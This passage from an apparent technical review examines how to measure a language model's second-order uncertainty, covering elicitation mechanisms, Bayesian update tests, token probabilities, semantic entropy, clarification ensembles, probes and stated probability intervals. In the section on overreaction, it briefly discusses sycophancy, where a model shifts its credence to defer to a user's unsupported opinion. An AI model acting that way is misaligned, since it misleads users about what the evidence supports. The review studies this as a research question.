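These figures assume that the models are risk-neutral and care about the stated payoffs. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those the user specified. A model may also have learned to gather information before acting, whatever the information is worth. To check for this, the observer could offer to sell the result of an unrelated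 coin toss, for which neither model should pay anything.

A model can also make the opposite error and fail to seek information when it is unsure. Pal and colleagues' models did not always search when their confidence was low. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), reasoning before answering made models' inferences from evidence more like people's, but it only partly closed the gap in how they chose which evidence to sample. A model's unwillingness to give up much for information is therefore weaker evidence that its credence is settled than a small update is.

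### Eliciting an agent's forecast of its own credence

*Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2018) uses the same idea to elicit the full distribution of credences that an agent expects to have later. In its example, two people about to take a pass-fail test each have a credence of 0.5 in passing. One expects to learn nothing from taking it, while the other expects to know the result as soon as it is over. An experimenter offers each person either $6 for certain or the right to pick one of two bets after the test but before the grade. One bet pays $10 for a pass and the other pays $10 for a fail. The right to pick is worth $5 to the first person, who takes the $6 instead, and $10 to the second, who takes the right to pick.

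Their general procedure has four steps:

1. Before the evidence arrives, the agent reports a distribution over the credence P that it will have afterwards.
2. The experimenter draws two numbers, A and B, evenly between 0 and 1.
3. The experimenter uses the report to calculate the average of max(B, P), the larger of B and P. If A is at least this large, the agent receives A and the procedure ends.
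4. Otherwise the agent sees the evidence, then chooses between receiving B for certain and receiving 1 if the event occurs.

At the last step, an agent with credence P takes the larger of B and P. Waiting is therefore worth v, the average of max(B, P) under the agent's actual distribution. Suppose the agent's report implies a value of w instead. If w is too high, the agent will sometimes have to wait when A would have been worth more, and if w is too low, it will sometimes receive an A worth less than waiting. Averaged over the possible values of A, the loss is (w − v)²/2, which is zero only when w equals v.

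The agent doesn't know B when it reports, so its report has to give the right value for every B. Only the true distribution does this, because the average of max(B, P) grows with B at a rate equal to the probability that P is no higher than B. If the evidence is one toss of a coin and B is 0.55, waiting is worth 0.608 to the model with the flat curve and 0.55 to the model with the narrow one. The difference is the 5.8 cents from the ticket example.

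The payments depend on a single outcome, yet no penalty based on a single outcome can give an agent an incentive to make an honest second-order report. These results are compatible because the agent here acts twice, and its second choice uses information it didn't have when it made its report. If no evidence arrived between the report and the second choice, P would equal 0.5 for both models and they would have the same incentives.

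Chambers and Lambert show that an agent has a reason to misreport its later credence under a seemingly simpler method, which scores a forecast of that credence against the later report and scores the report against the outcome. Shifting the later report by 0.01 from the true credence towards the forecast raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001, but it can improve the forecast's score by an amount proportional to the shift. They raise this objection to two papers by the economist Edi Karni.

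In another of Karni's mechanisms, the agent reports only the lowest and highest credence it might have later, and the experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below the reported range, the agent gets a ticket that wins a prize if the event occurs. If r is above the range, it gets a chance r of the same prize. If r is inside the range, it sees the evidence and then chooses between the ticket and the chance r, but for a slightly smaller prize. An agent that reports too wide a range sometimes accepts the smaller prize for a choice it could have made without the evidence, while one that reports too narrow a range sometimes loses the chance to use evidence that would have improved its choice.

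If the evidence is one toss, the true ranges are 0.333 to 0.667 for the flat curve and 0.495 to 0.505 for the narrow one. The fee has to be very small for agents to report these ranges. If it is 1% of the prize, an expected-utility agent with the flat curve does best by reporting about 0.343 to 0.653. The agent with the narrow curve does best by never waiting, because watching a toss raises its chance of winning by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

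A tester who controls what a language model sees often won't need these mechanisms, because they can show the model the evidence and record its new credence. The mechanisms are more useful when the model will get information that the tester can't easily interpret, for example by reasoning for a long time or reading a technical document. The tester could ask the model beforehand how far its credence is likely to move, then compare the forecasts with the actual changes over many questions. If the model forecast large changes but its credence rarely moved much, it would be misjudging its own second-order uncertainty.

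### Settled relative to which evidence?

Chambers and Lambert's two test-takers expect to learn different amounts, but how much someone expects to learn depends on the evidence as well as on the person. The same is true in the coin example. If somebody offers to reveal the result of the toss that the 55-cent ticket depends on, both models should pay up to 22.5 cents, because each has an even chance of gaining 45 cents. Evidence can distinguish the models only if it is about the coin's other tosses.

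A one-off fact can't be repeated like a coin toss, so the spread depends on which evidence one has in mind, as in the Madrid kiosk example. The table shows the spread for a model that gives a 70% probability that the kiosk was green. Each witness is equally accurate whether or not the kiosk was green.

| Evidence the model might receive | Credence afterwards | Variance of that credence |
|---|---|---|
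| None | 0.70 | 0 |
| A witness who is right 60% of the time | 0.78 or 0.61 | 0.007 |
| A witness who is right 80% of the time | 0.90 or 0.37 | 0.067 |
| A clear photograph | 1 or 0 | 0.21 |

All four rows describe the same model in the same state, so "How sure are you of your 70%?" has no definite answer until the asker specifies a body of evidence.

If a Bayesian has credence p in a claim, the squared changes in that credence from now until the truth is known have an expected sum of p(1 − p), however many steps the evidence arrives in. Two models that both assign 70% therefore have the same expected sum, 0.21. But if one model has already learned the colours of most of Madrid's kiosks, little of its sum would come from a survey of the kiosks and nearly all of it would come from the photograph.

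In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) looked for a rule that would pick out the right evidence. Following de Finetti, Pearl says that people are unsure of a probability when they are aware of "contingencies" that are fairly likely and would change it substantially. For a coin from a dishonest gambler, these might be that the coin is fair (80% likely) or that its bias is 0.4 or 0.6 (10% likely each). The credence in heads is then 0.5, with a variance of 0.002. But de Finetti had warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same credence.

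Pearl uses two cases to narrow down which evidence is relevant. In the first, a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would settle how the coin landed, but learning that it exists makes nobody less sure that the probability of heads is 50%. This suggests excluding an event's effects from the relevant evidence. In the second case, which Pearl takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is there. After asking many questions, the doctor may still say 10%, but with more confidence, since further questions would change the estimate little. If the patient instead refuses to answer anything, the doctor's initial 10% is no more settled than before, so the relevant evidence isn't limited to what the doctor can still obtain.

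Pearl's solution is to count only the direct causes of the event and of the observations already made. This rules out the photograph of the kiosk, which is an effect of the kiosk's colour. But the level of confidence then depends on how the agent divides the world into causes. Pearl acknowledges that if an agent represented the full physics of a coin toss, its credence would swing between 0 and 1 with the starting conditions, so it would have no confidence in 50% even for a fair coin. Reversing an arrow in the causal model also changes the level of confidence, even when every joint probability stays the same.

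This is a serious difficulty for an observer of behaviour. Two agents with the same joint probabilities would accept the same bets on those events and, if Bayesian, make the same updates, yet Pearl's rule could give them different levels of confidence. An evaluator who names the evidence in the question doesn't have to guess which causes a language model represents. The evidence can be hypothetical, as the case of the uncooperative patient shows. The evaluator can ask how far a model's 70% would move if it saw a list of every other kiosk's colour, even if nobody has such a list.

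### Testing whether credences drift

Once the evidence is fixed, the movement of a model's credence measures second-order uncertainty only if the model updates properly. One requirement, called the martingale property, is that its current credence equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by the probability it gives each. A model that expected its credence to rise would already have a reason to raise it. The model with the flat curve satisfies this requirement, because it expects to move to 0.667 or 0.333 with equal probability, and these average 0.5.

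Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property by having models continue a sequence of data. They point out that a second-order distribution can be identified from whole continuations, but not from the probability of the next item. If one of our models wrote thousands of further tosses, the share of heads would be, in effect, a random draw from its curve. Many such continuations would show the whole curve, provided the model's predictions didn't drift as it wrote.

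In one experiment, the models saw 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they continued the sequence for another 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more common when they continued for 100. In the main test with normally distributed numbers instead of tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simulated medical task.

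Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread of the continuations shrank as Bayesian updating requires when the models saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian pattern. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the method applies to any model that can continue a sequence.

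Kim and colleagues extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and read the probability of each option from the output layer at every step. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Placing a few answers from separate conversations at the start of the sequence reduced the drift, and so did training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

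They suggest that a model has a coherent belief that it can access only by answering repeatedly. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when its answers came from sequences without starting answers. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. If the probabilities the sequences settled on were the model's real belief, they should not depend so much on how the sequence began.

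Stability is also weak evidence about second-order uncertainty. Suppose a model picks option A with probability 0.7 and then repeats its first answer forever. In 70% of sequences, its later probability of giving A is 1, and in the rest it is 0, so the average stays at 0.7 and the martingale property holds. The variance of that later probability is 0.21, the maximum possible for a mean of 0.7. A model that ignored its earlier answers and always gave A a probability of 0.7 would also satisfy the property, with zero variance. The variances differ because the first model copies itself, which has no bearing on what either model knows about the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

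*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares models' updates directly with Bayes' rule. The study tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence into their beliefs and measured the "information processing gap", which is how far an update departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong in some way. For example, if a model misjudges how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, a correct calculation will preserve the error, while a heuristic may happen to correct for it.

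This finding complicates any measurement of resilience, because a model's apparent variance may depend on how the tester has it process the evidence, and the Bayesian method may not be the one it uses for ordinary answers. A tester should therefore present the evidence in the way the model will encounter it in use.

Capability and reasoning both seem to affect how well models update on evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a strong correlation (0.906) between a measure of agreement with Bayes' rule and the logarithm of model size. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models across several families and release years failed to update accurately without reasoning in games of twenty questions and in a simulated protein environment. As the number of experiments grew, the probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points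 behind an ideal reference.

### Overreaction and yielding to the user

A model can satisfy the martingale property and still move too far or not far enough. Suppose an agent has the narrow curve, Beta(50, 50), but treats each toss as if it were 50 tosses. After one head, its credence will be (50 + 50)/(100 + 50), or 0.667. An agent with the flat curve that counts each toss once will also reach 0.667, and the two agents' credences will match after any other record of tosses. An observer who sees only the updates can identify only the ratio between the weight the agent gives to a new toss and the weight of its existing opinion.

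Bets made before the evidence arrives could distinguish these two agents. If the first agent prices tickets from its narrow curve, it will pay 25.2 cents for a ticket on two heads, which implies a credence of 0.505 in a second head after seeing the first. But when it sees the first head, it will move to 0.667. The second agent will pay 33.3 cents, which implies the 0.667 it will move to. A tester who wants to infer second-order uncertainty from updates should therefore check them against prices for bets on pairs of tosses.

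Language models appear to update too little on evidence in some cases and too much in others. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models ignored new data in favour of their initial opinions. A rational agent should not be able to predict the direction of its next update, although it may be able to predict the size. The models updated more on new data than a rational agent would. Their stated beliefs agreed well with the beliefs implied by their choices, so the overreaction was not confined to what they wrote. But models that started with too wide a prior distribution would also move too far on average, so this evidence may not show whether they gave too much weight to the data or too little to what they already knew.

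Ilanyan and Jain found something closer to underreaction in a two-player poker game (*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*). They elicited 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B and compared them with two Bayesian answers, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only answer. An observer who measured resilience by showing this model an opponent's bet could mistake a failure to interpret the bet for a settled opinion.

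Coin tosses may be easier for models to interpret. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from skewed starting credences. This doesn't show that models also follow Bayes' rule with medical evidence or in poker, where their credences may move differently with evidence.

The way a tester asks can also change the answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models came close to Bayesian answers overall, but the order of the questions substantially affected the final probabilities they reported. Asking for the credences before and after the evidence in separate conversations would avoid this, but would add differences between runs. If each answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average squared difference between two answers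 will be 0.005 even when the evidence has no effect, which is twice the second-order variance of the model with the narrow curve. Averaging many runs before subtracting would remove most of this error.

Deference to the user is a more serious problem, because it can look exactly like learning. Suppose a user says, "I tossed it once and got heads, so I think it favours heads", and a model with the narrow curve moves from 50% to 60% in deference to the user. The implied variance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, about twenty times the true value, so the model would seem very uncertain about the coin's bias despite having a long record for that coin.

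*BASIL* (2025) uses a Bayesian framework to assess this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. Such a framework is needed because changing one's mind when somebody disagrees can be rational. A user who has inspected the coin may know something, and an agent should then move further the less settled its credence is and the more reliable it thinks the user is. A small move may therefore mean that the model has a settled credence or distrusts the user, while a large one may mean that it is unsure, trusts the user or is being sycophantic. The same ambiguity affects Pal and colleagues' study, in which models were told that their answers were wrong.

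A tester could separate these explanations with three conversations. The first would report the toss as a log entry, with no opinion attached. The second would give the user's opinion with no toss, and the third would add that the opinion is a pure guess. A model that responds only to evidence should change its credence in the first conversation, by an amount that depends on the coin's previous record, and stay at 50% in the third. If the guess changes its credence as much as the toss does, then changes in its credence during ordinary conversation can't be used to estimate its second-order uncertainty.

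## What token probabilities and repeated samples measure

A language model's token probabilities are forecasts of text, and its repeated answers can differ for reasons that have little to do with second-order uncertainty. These measures may not show the model's credences more directly than its bets or stated probabilities do, even though they seem to.

### From logits to token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

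exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", and every other token is negligible. The probability of "yes" is then 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The logits are the same in all three cases, so the observer has to decide which temperature to use.

Pretraining gives a reason to choose 1. The model learns to predict the next token of existing texts under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so it does best when its token probabilities match its credences about the next token. But the probability that the next word is "yes" can differ from the probability that the answer is yes. If most people who write about a popular myth believe it, a model that has learned the myth is false should still assign a high probability to "yes" after a question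 about whether the myth is true.

Later training can break the link between a model's token probabilities and its credences. Suppose developers reward a model for each correct answer, and its credence in "yes" is 0.6. If it says "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, it is right with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of "yes" towards 100% while the credence stays at 60%.

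Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared the answers and token probabilities that open models available in May 2024 gave for dice, coins and random choices. To get a model's "stated answer", they asked a multiple-choice question, such as how likely a die is to land on 2. To get its "revealed belief", they described a fair die, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The larger models' stated answers about a single die were almost always right, but most models' token probabilities favoured face 1.

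The token probabilities were sometimes more accurate than the stated answers. When the text said that a four-sided die had landed on an even number greater than 2, Qwen2 72B's token probabilities were within four percentage points of the correct values, but its stated answer was almost always wrong. Models trained to follow instructions never had more accurate token probabilities than their base versions, and often had less accurate ones.

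Mondal and colleagues say that these distributions reflect a model's "exact" beliefs, which seems too strong. Writers who make up a die roll may not choose all six faces equally often, so a model could be certain that a die is fair and still assign "1" a higher probability than "5" as the next token.

### Adding up different phrasings

A model can express one answer in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a patient who needs "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. A model might give these phrases probabilities of 45% and 15% under one prompt, and 20% and 40% when the prompt is reworded. The more likely phrase changes, but their combined probability stays at 60%.

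In Dixon's method, the researcher decides in advance which phrases express which state of the world. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the phrases for each state, leaves out phrases that express none of the states, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. This rescaling can magnify errors. If errors in grouping and measurement add up to 0.03, the final probabilities can be off by a total of 0.075 when the phrases assigned to states cover 80% of the probability, and by 0.30 when they cover only 20%.

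The researcher then uses cases where the correct probabilities are known to fit a function that converts these totals into probabilities of the states. The conversion works only if different correct probabilities lead to different phrase probabilities, which is an identification condition.

Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models. The entropy of the phrase probabilities was essentially uncorrelated with the entropy of the correct probabilities before calibration, but the correlation was 0.74 afterwards. On 200 summaries of financial data, the phrase probabilities gave the right category 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities the same model wrote out. Paraphrasing the prompt rarely changed the estimates much, but putting the evidence before the definitions of the states often did.

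Dixon's function is meant to estimate the probability that the evidence supports, and Dixon does not claim that it measures a model's "true belief". If a model had a credence of 90% whenever the evidence supported 70%, the calibration step would lower the 90% to 70%. That would help a doctor who relied on the model, but the corrected figure would not show that the model was overconfident.

### One distribution is a single point

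Suppose an observer has solved these problems and can read a model's credences from its token probabilities. With three possible answers, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one answer. A simplex generalizes this triangle to any number of answers. A second-order distribution spreads weight over the simplex, and a credal set covers a region of it. A single next-token distribution is only one point in the simplex, even if the model might write a range of probabilities when asked.

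For heads and tails, the simplex is a line from 0 to 1, and both of our models are at 0.5. Any statistic computed from that distribution, such as its entropy or the gap between the two most likely answers, is therefore the same for both. The logits contain one piece of information that the probabilities don't, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a training loss that depends only on the probabilities does not push that constant to reflect how much the model knows.

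### Why repeated answers differ

If a model answers in one token, sampling it repeatedly adds nothing to the token probabilities, because the frequencies of its answers only estimate them. If it reasons before answering, each run can end with a different distribution over answers, so the spread of the answers may contain new information. That spread has at least four possible sources.

| Source of spread | Example | What would reduce it |
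|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | A model simulating a fair coin writes "heads" in half the runs | Seeing how the coin landed |
| Ambiguity in the question | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films | Naming the film |
| Different chains of reasoning | One run considers a patient's family history and another overlooks it | Starting every answer from the same reasoning |
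| Uncertainty about the right probability | A model guesses a new bias for an unfamiliar coin in each run | Seeing the coin tossed |

Only the last of these is second-order uncertainty, and it can exist without causing any spread. A model with the flat curve can average over the possible biases and output "50%" every time. Spread can also occur without second-order uncertainty, for example when the reasoning differs between runs, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's study.

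### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the method samples several answers, uses a separate language model to group those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

Measuring entropy over meanings rather than sentences prevents differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as an example of two sentences with the same meaning. If a model writes each of these three times in ten and a single sentence naming Lyon the other four times, the entropy is 1.57 bits over sentences but 0.97 bits over meanings.

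Later work found several weaknesses in the method. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that it treats two compatible answers as competing ones when the implication runs only one way, as when "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse. Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average. If two answers with different meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 1 bit, but two samples will agree half the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is half a bit. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating how many meanings the sample has missed.

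*Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a problem with semantic entropy that more samples would not solve. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy also can't distinguish our two coins. Both models have an entropy of 1 bit when asked how the next toss will land, and an entropy of zero when asked how likely heads is, because both always answer "50%".

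### Clarification ensembles

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate ambiguity from the other sources of spread. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under study answers each of them. If X is the question, C a clarification and Y the answer, then

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)].

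The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the question is clarified. The middle term is the difference between them and measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. Hou and colleagues use it as their measure of ambiguity.

For instance, a model might always name the right voice actor for the snake when the question specifies the film, but give each of the two actors' names half the time when it doesn't. The total entropy without the film specified is 1 bit. Specifying the film reduces it to zero, so the method attributes the whole bit to ambiguity.

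The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, some of them ambiguous. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one. Guessing scores 50%. Their method scored 71.7%, against 54.9% for semantic entropy. When it used the dataset's own clarifications, it scored 89.8%, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the possible meanings.

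Hou and colleagues note that the remaining entropy estimates the model's ignorance only if ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty. A coin toss violates this assumption. "Will this coin land heads on its next toss?" needs no clarification, so the method would attribute the full bit of entropy to ignorance even if the model correctly believed the coin was fair.

A model's ignorance can also distort the measure of ambiguity. Suppose a model has learned nothing about either film and gives each name half the time, whichever film the question specifies. Clarifying the question then doesn't change how often the model gives each name, so the method finds no ambiguity in a question that has two meanings. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prove that this can happen, and that the measure can be too high if a model responds differently to two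 clarifications with the same meaning. They propose counting and weighing the possible interpretations without asking for answers. This raised the average score across three benchmarks slightly, from 60.9% to 63.3%, and used far less computation.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of the model's knowledge and aim to measure the ambiguity that a particular model can recognise. In their *Jungle Book* example, a model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to offer. They ask a model for every plausible answer, have it write a clarified question for each, and keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the clarified question. This method is better suited to studying a model's own state, but it doesn't measure how settled the model's probability is for any of the answers it has available.

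### Probes for what is knowable

Another approach uses the model's internal activity. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. They collected tokens about which a small model was uncertain, and counted a token as knowable if a larger model was nearly certain about it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the small model's internal activity as input, to predict which tokens were knowable.

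For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 on Wikipedia articles. The small model's entropy alone gave 0.54, because the researchers had chosen tokens with similar entropy. The probe was trained on Wikipedia but still scored 0.79 on code. However, these tests left out borderline cases, and including them reduced the probe's accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

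This is good evidence that a model's internal activity contains information that its next-token entropy lacks, but weaker evidence that the model represents its own ignorance. The probe predicts another model's confidence, and it may do so by recognising that a name or date comes next. The labels also treat a fact missing from both models as unknowable.

A second experiment more closely resembles the two-coin case. The researchers trained a small model on questions with one-bit answers. For some questions, they picked the answer at random once and kept it, as with Savage's trick penny. For others, they drew a new answer every time, as with tosses of a fair coin. A marker in each question showed which type it was. In the examples they report, the model initially gave both answers about the same probability. After one exposure to the question with an answer, it gave that answer a higher probability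 only if the question was of the fixed type. The test uses the same principle as bets on paired outcomes, but with token probabilities instead of prices.

The method worked less well on ordinary text, where no marker shows the type of question. Its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 for LLaMA models and barely above chance for Pythia models. A model may also repeat a token merely because it has just appeared in the context, which would look like learning from it.

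### Probability sets from fine-tuned copies

Using several models can produce a range of probabilities for an answer instead of a single value. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* trains five adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, for one language model. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, position in the network and sample of the training data. The credal set consists of the five resulting distributions and every weighted average of them, so an answer's probability interval runs from the lowest probability any adapter gives it to the highest.

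The method returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability across the adapters exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. If Paris has an interval from 0.55 to 0.80 and Lyon has one from 0.10 to 0.40, it returns "Paris". If the interval for Paris starts at 0.35, it returns both cities. Averaging the adapters would hide whether they disagree, because five adapters that are each certain of a different answer have the same average as five that all give every answer 20%. For open-ended questions, the method groups answers by meaning and raises each group's upper limit by the probability of any answers it did not write out.

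The study used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the method committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. On questions about a passage, it committed 31–48% of the time, but only 4–8% when the researchers substituted the wrong passage. A measure of missing evidence should produce this drop.

Much of the benefit may come simply from having five adapters. When Gemma answered only the 80% of passage questions on which it was most confident, accuracy was 85.0% with the credal method, 84.5% with the average of the same adapters, and 78.0% with the better version of semantic entropy. The credal method's advantage over averaging was about eight percentage points in some other tests and absent in a few.

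The designer's choices also affect the width of the intervals, since adding another adapter can widen an interval but never narrow it. Adapters may agree because of shared training instead of evidence. The Gemma adapters committed to an answer on 97% of harmful requests, against 38% of harmless ones, because safety training had taught them all to refuse harmful requests. All five adapters can also inherit the original model's errors.

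### One uncertain model or several confident ones?

Disagreement among adapters gives some information about the evidence, because if the training data settled a question, copies trained on it in slightly different ways should mostly agree. But suppose one copy gives a claim 80%, another gives it 20%, and neither would change its credence much after seeing new evidence. The interval runs from 20% to 80% even though each copy's credence is stable. If a developer released only the first copy, the second would have no effect on the first copy's bets or updates.

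The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens a credal set to a committee, and here the five adapters are an actual committee. If a developer deploys all five with the commitment rule, the whole system acts like an agent with a probability interval, and the adapters' disagreement is the system's second-order uncertainty. That does not make it the uncertainty of any one adapter or of the original model.

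Repeated samples are a harder case because they all come from the same weights, yet each run's reasoning can lead to a credence that the other runs don't share. To test whether the spread in credences reflects anything about a single run, researchers could measure it on many questions, then give one run on each question some relevant evidence. If credences moved further on the questions where runs had disagreed more, the spread would be a useful sign of how unsettled each run's credence was. If not, the spread might just be noise in the reasoning.

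Models in different states can give the same spread of answers. Suppose two models each guess, in 1,000 separate conversations, whether a device will light up red or blue when pressed. One model has a record of 98 presses, half of them red, and gives red a probability of 50% in every conversation. The other has no record. In each conversation, it picks a probability uniformly at random between 0 and 100% and answers "red" with that probability. Both models answer "red" in about 500 conversations and have a semantic entropy of about 1 bit.

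An observer could tell these models apart by drawing two answers after each piece of reasoning. The answers would match half the time for the model with the record and two thirds of the time for the model without one. But if the model without a record averaged over the possible chances instead of picking one, it would give red a 50% chance in every run, and its paired answers would also match half the time. No number of samples would then distinguish the two models, but showing both the result of one more press would, because the model without a record would change its credence much more.

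## Asking language models for probability intervals

An observer can ask a model for a range of probabilities instead of inferring from its samples how unsettled its probability is. The model with a long record for its coin might answer "40% to 60%", and the model with no record "0% to 100%". In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) designed prompts that ask for such ranges and tested them mainly on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

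### Betting prices and intervals

Yang and colleagues call uncertainty first-order when it comes from the question and no further knowledge would reduce it, for example because several answers are correct. They call all other uncertainty second-order, and use a separate prompt for each kind.

To measure first-order uncertainty, the procedure lists the possible answers and, for each one, asks for the most the model would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if that answer is correct. It repeats the request until the prices sum to exactly $1. The score is the entropy of the prices.

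A sensible agent would not always bet at these prices. One of the paper's examples asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, and an agent that knew this would pay up to $1 for a ticket on either. But the prices must sum to $1, so the agent has to price each ticket at 50 cents, as it would for the two sides of a fair coin.

One way to measure second-order uncertainty is to ask the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers "defensible". The score for a single answer is the width of the interval between them. The score for a whole list of answers is the maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap, across all combinations of answers, between the upper and lower probability that the correct answer is in the combination.

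The number of combinations doubles with each extra answer, so they use an upper limit that is easier to calculate:

maximum mean imprecision ≤ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

This holds because the lower probability of any combination of answers is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers in it, and its upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers outside it. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the limit.

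For a coin with an interval from 0.40 to 0.60 on each side, the limit and the exact value are both 0.20. But if three answers each have an interval from 0.30 to 0.35, the exact value is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. The limit can also be above zero because an answer is missing from the list, even when every probability is settled. Suppose a model has settled credences of 0.3 in each of two listed answers and 0.4 in an unlisted answer. Its intervals have no width, but the limit is 0.4.

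### Changing the noise and the evidence separately

To test the prompts, Yang and colleagues built a task that let them control both kinds of uncertainty. Each letter of a string moves 13 places through the alphabet, and then the last letter moves to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Each letter of the result then has a probability p of changing to lower case. The model sees some worked examples and has to transform a new string. Capitalization doesn't affect the marking, so several versions of the answer are correct.

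Raising p makes the exact output harder to predict, however well the model knows the rule. Adding examples helps the model work out the rule but leaves the noise unchanged. The experiment included 25 runs of GPT-5 mini at each setting, with five sets of examples and five random seeds.

The researchers first used 80 examples and raised p from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty from stated probabilities (one minus the model's confidence in its answer) both rose roughly linearly, while the interval widths stayed almost flat. The researchers then held p at 0.25 and increased the number of examples from 0 to 80. The interval widths closely tracked the model's falling error rate, while the uncertainty from stated probabilities stayed high.

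The high plain score isn't necessarily a mistake. When p is 0.25, a four-letter answer has only a 32% chance of being all capitals, so a model that knew the rule perfectly but thought capitalization mattered should still doubt its exact answer.

The results are evidence that the interval widths track information. A model that merely gave wider intervals when it was less sure of its answer would have widened them as the noise increased. But the evidence comes from one small model and one rule, and the model could see how many examples it had.

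Yang and colleagues also tested two alternatives to stated intervals. The first is the range of probabilities from repeated runs or different models. Its width behaved much like that of the stated intervals. In the second, the model rates how possible each answer is, with scores that need not sum to 1. These scores also fell as the number of examples increased, but they were more sensitive to noise.

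### Predicting mistakes on ordinary questions

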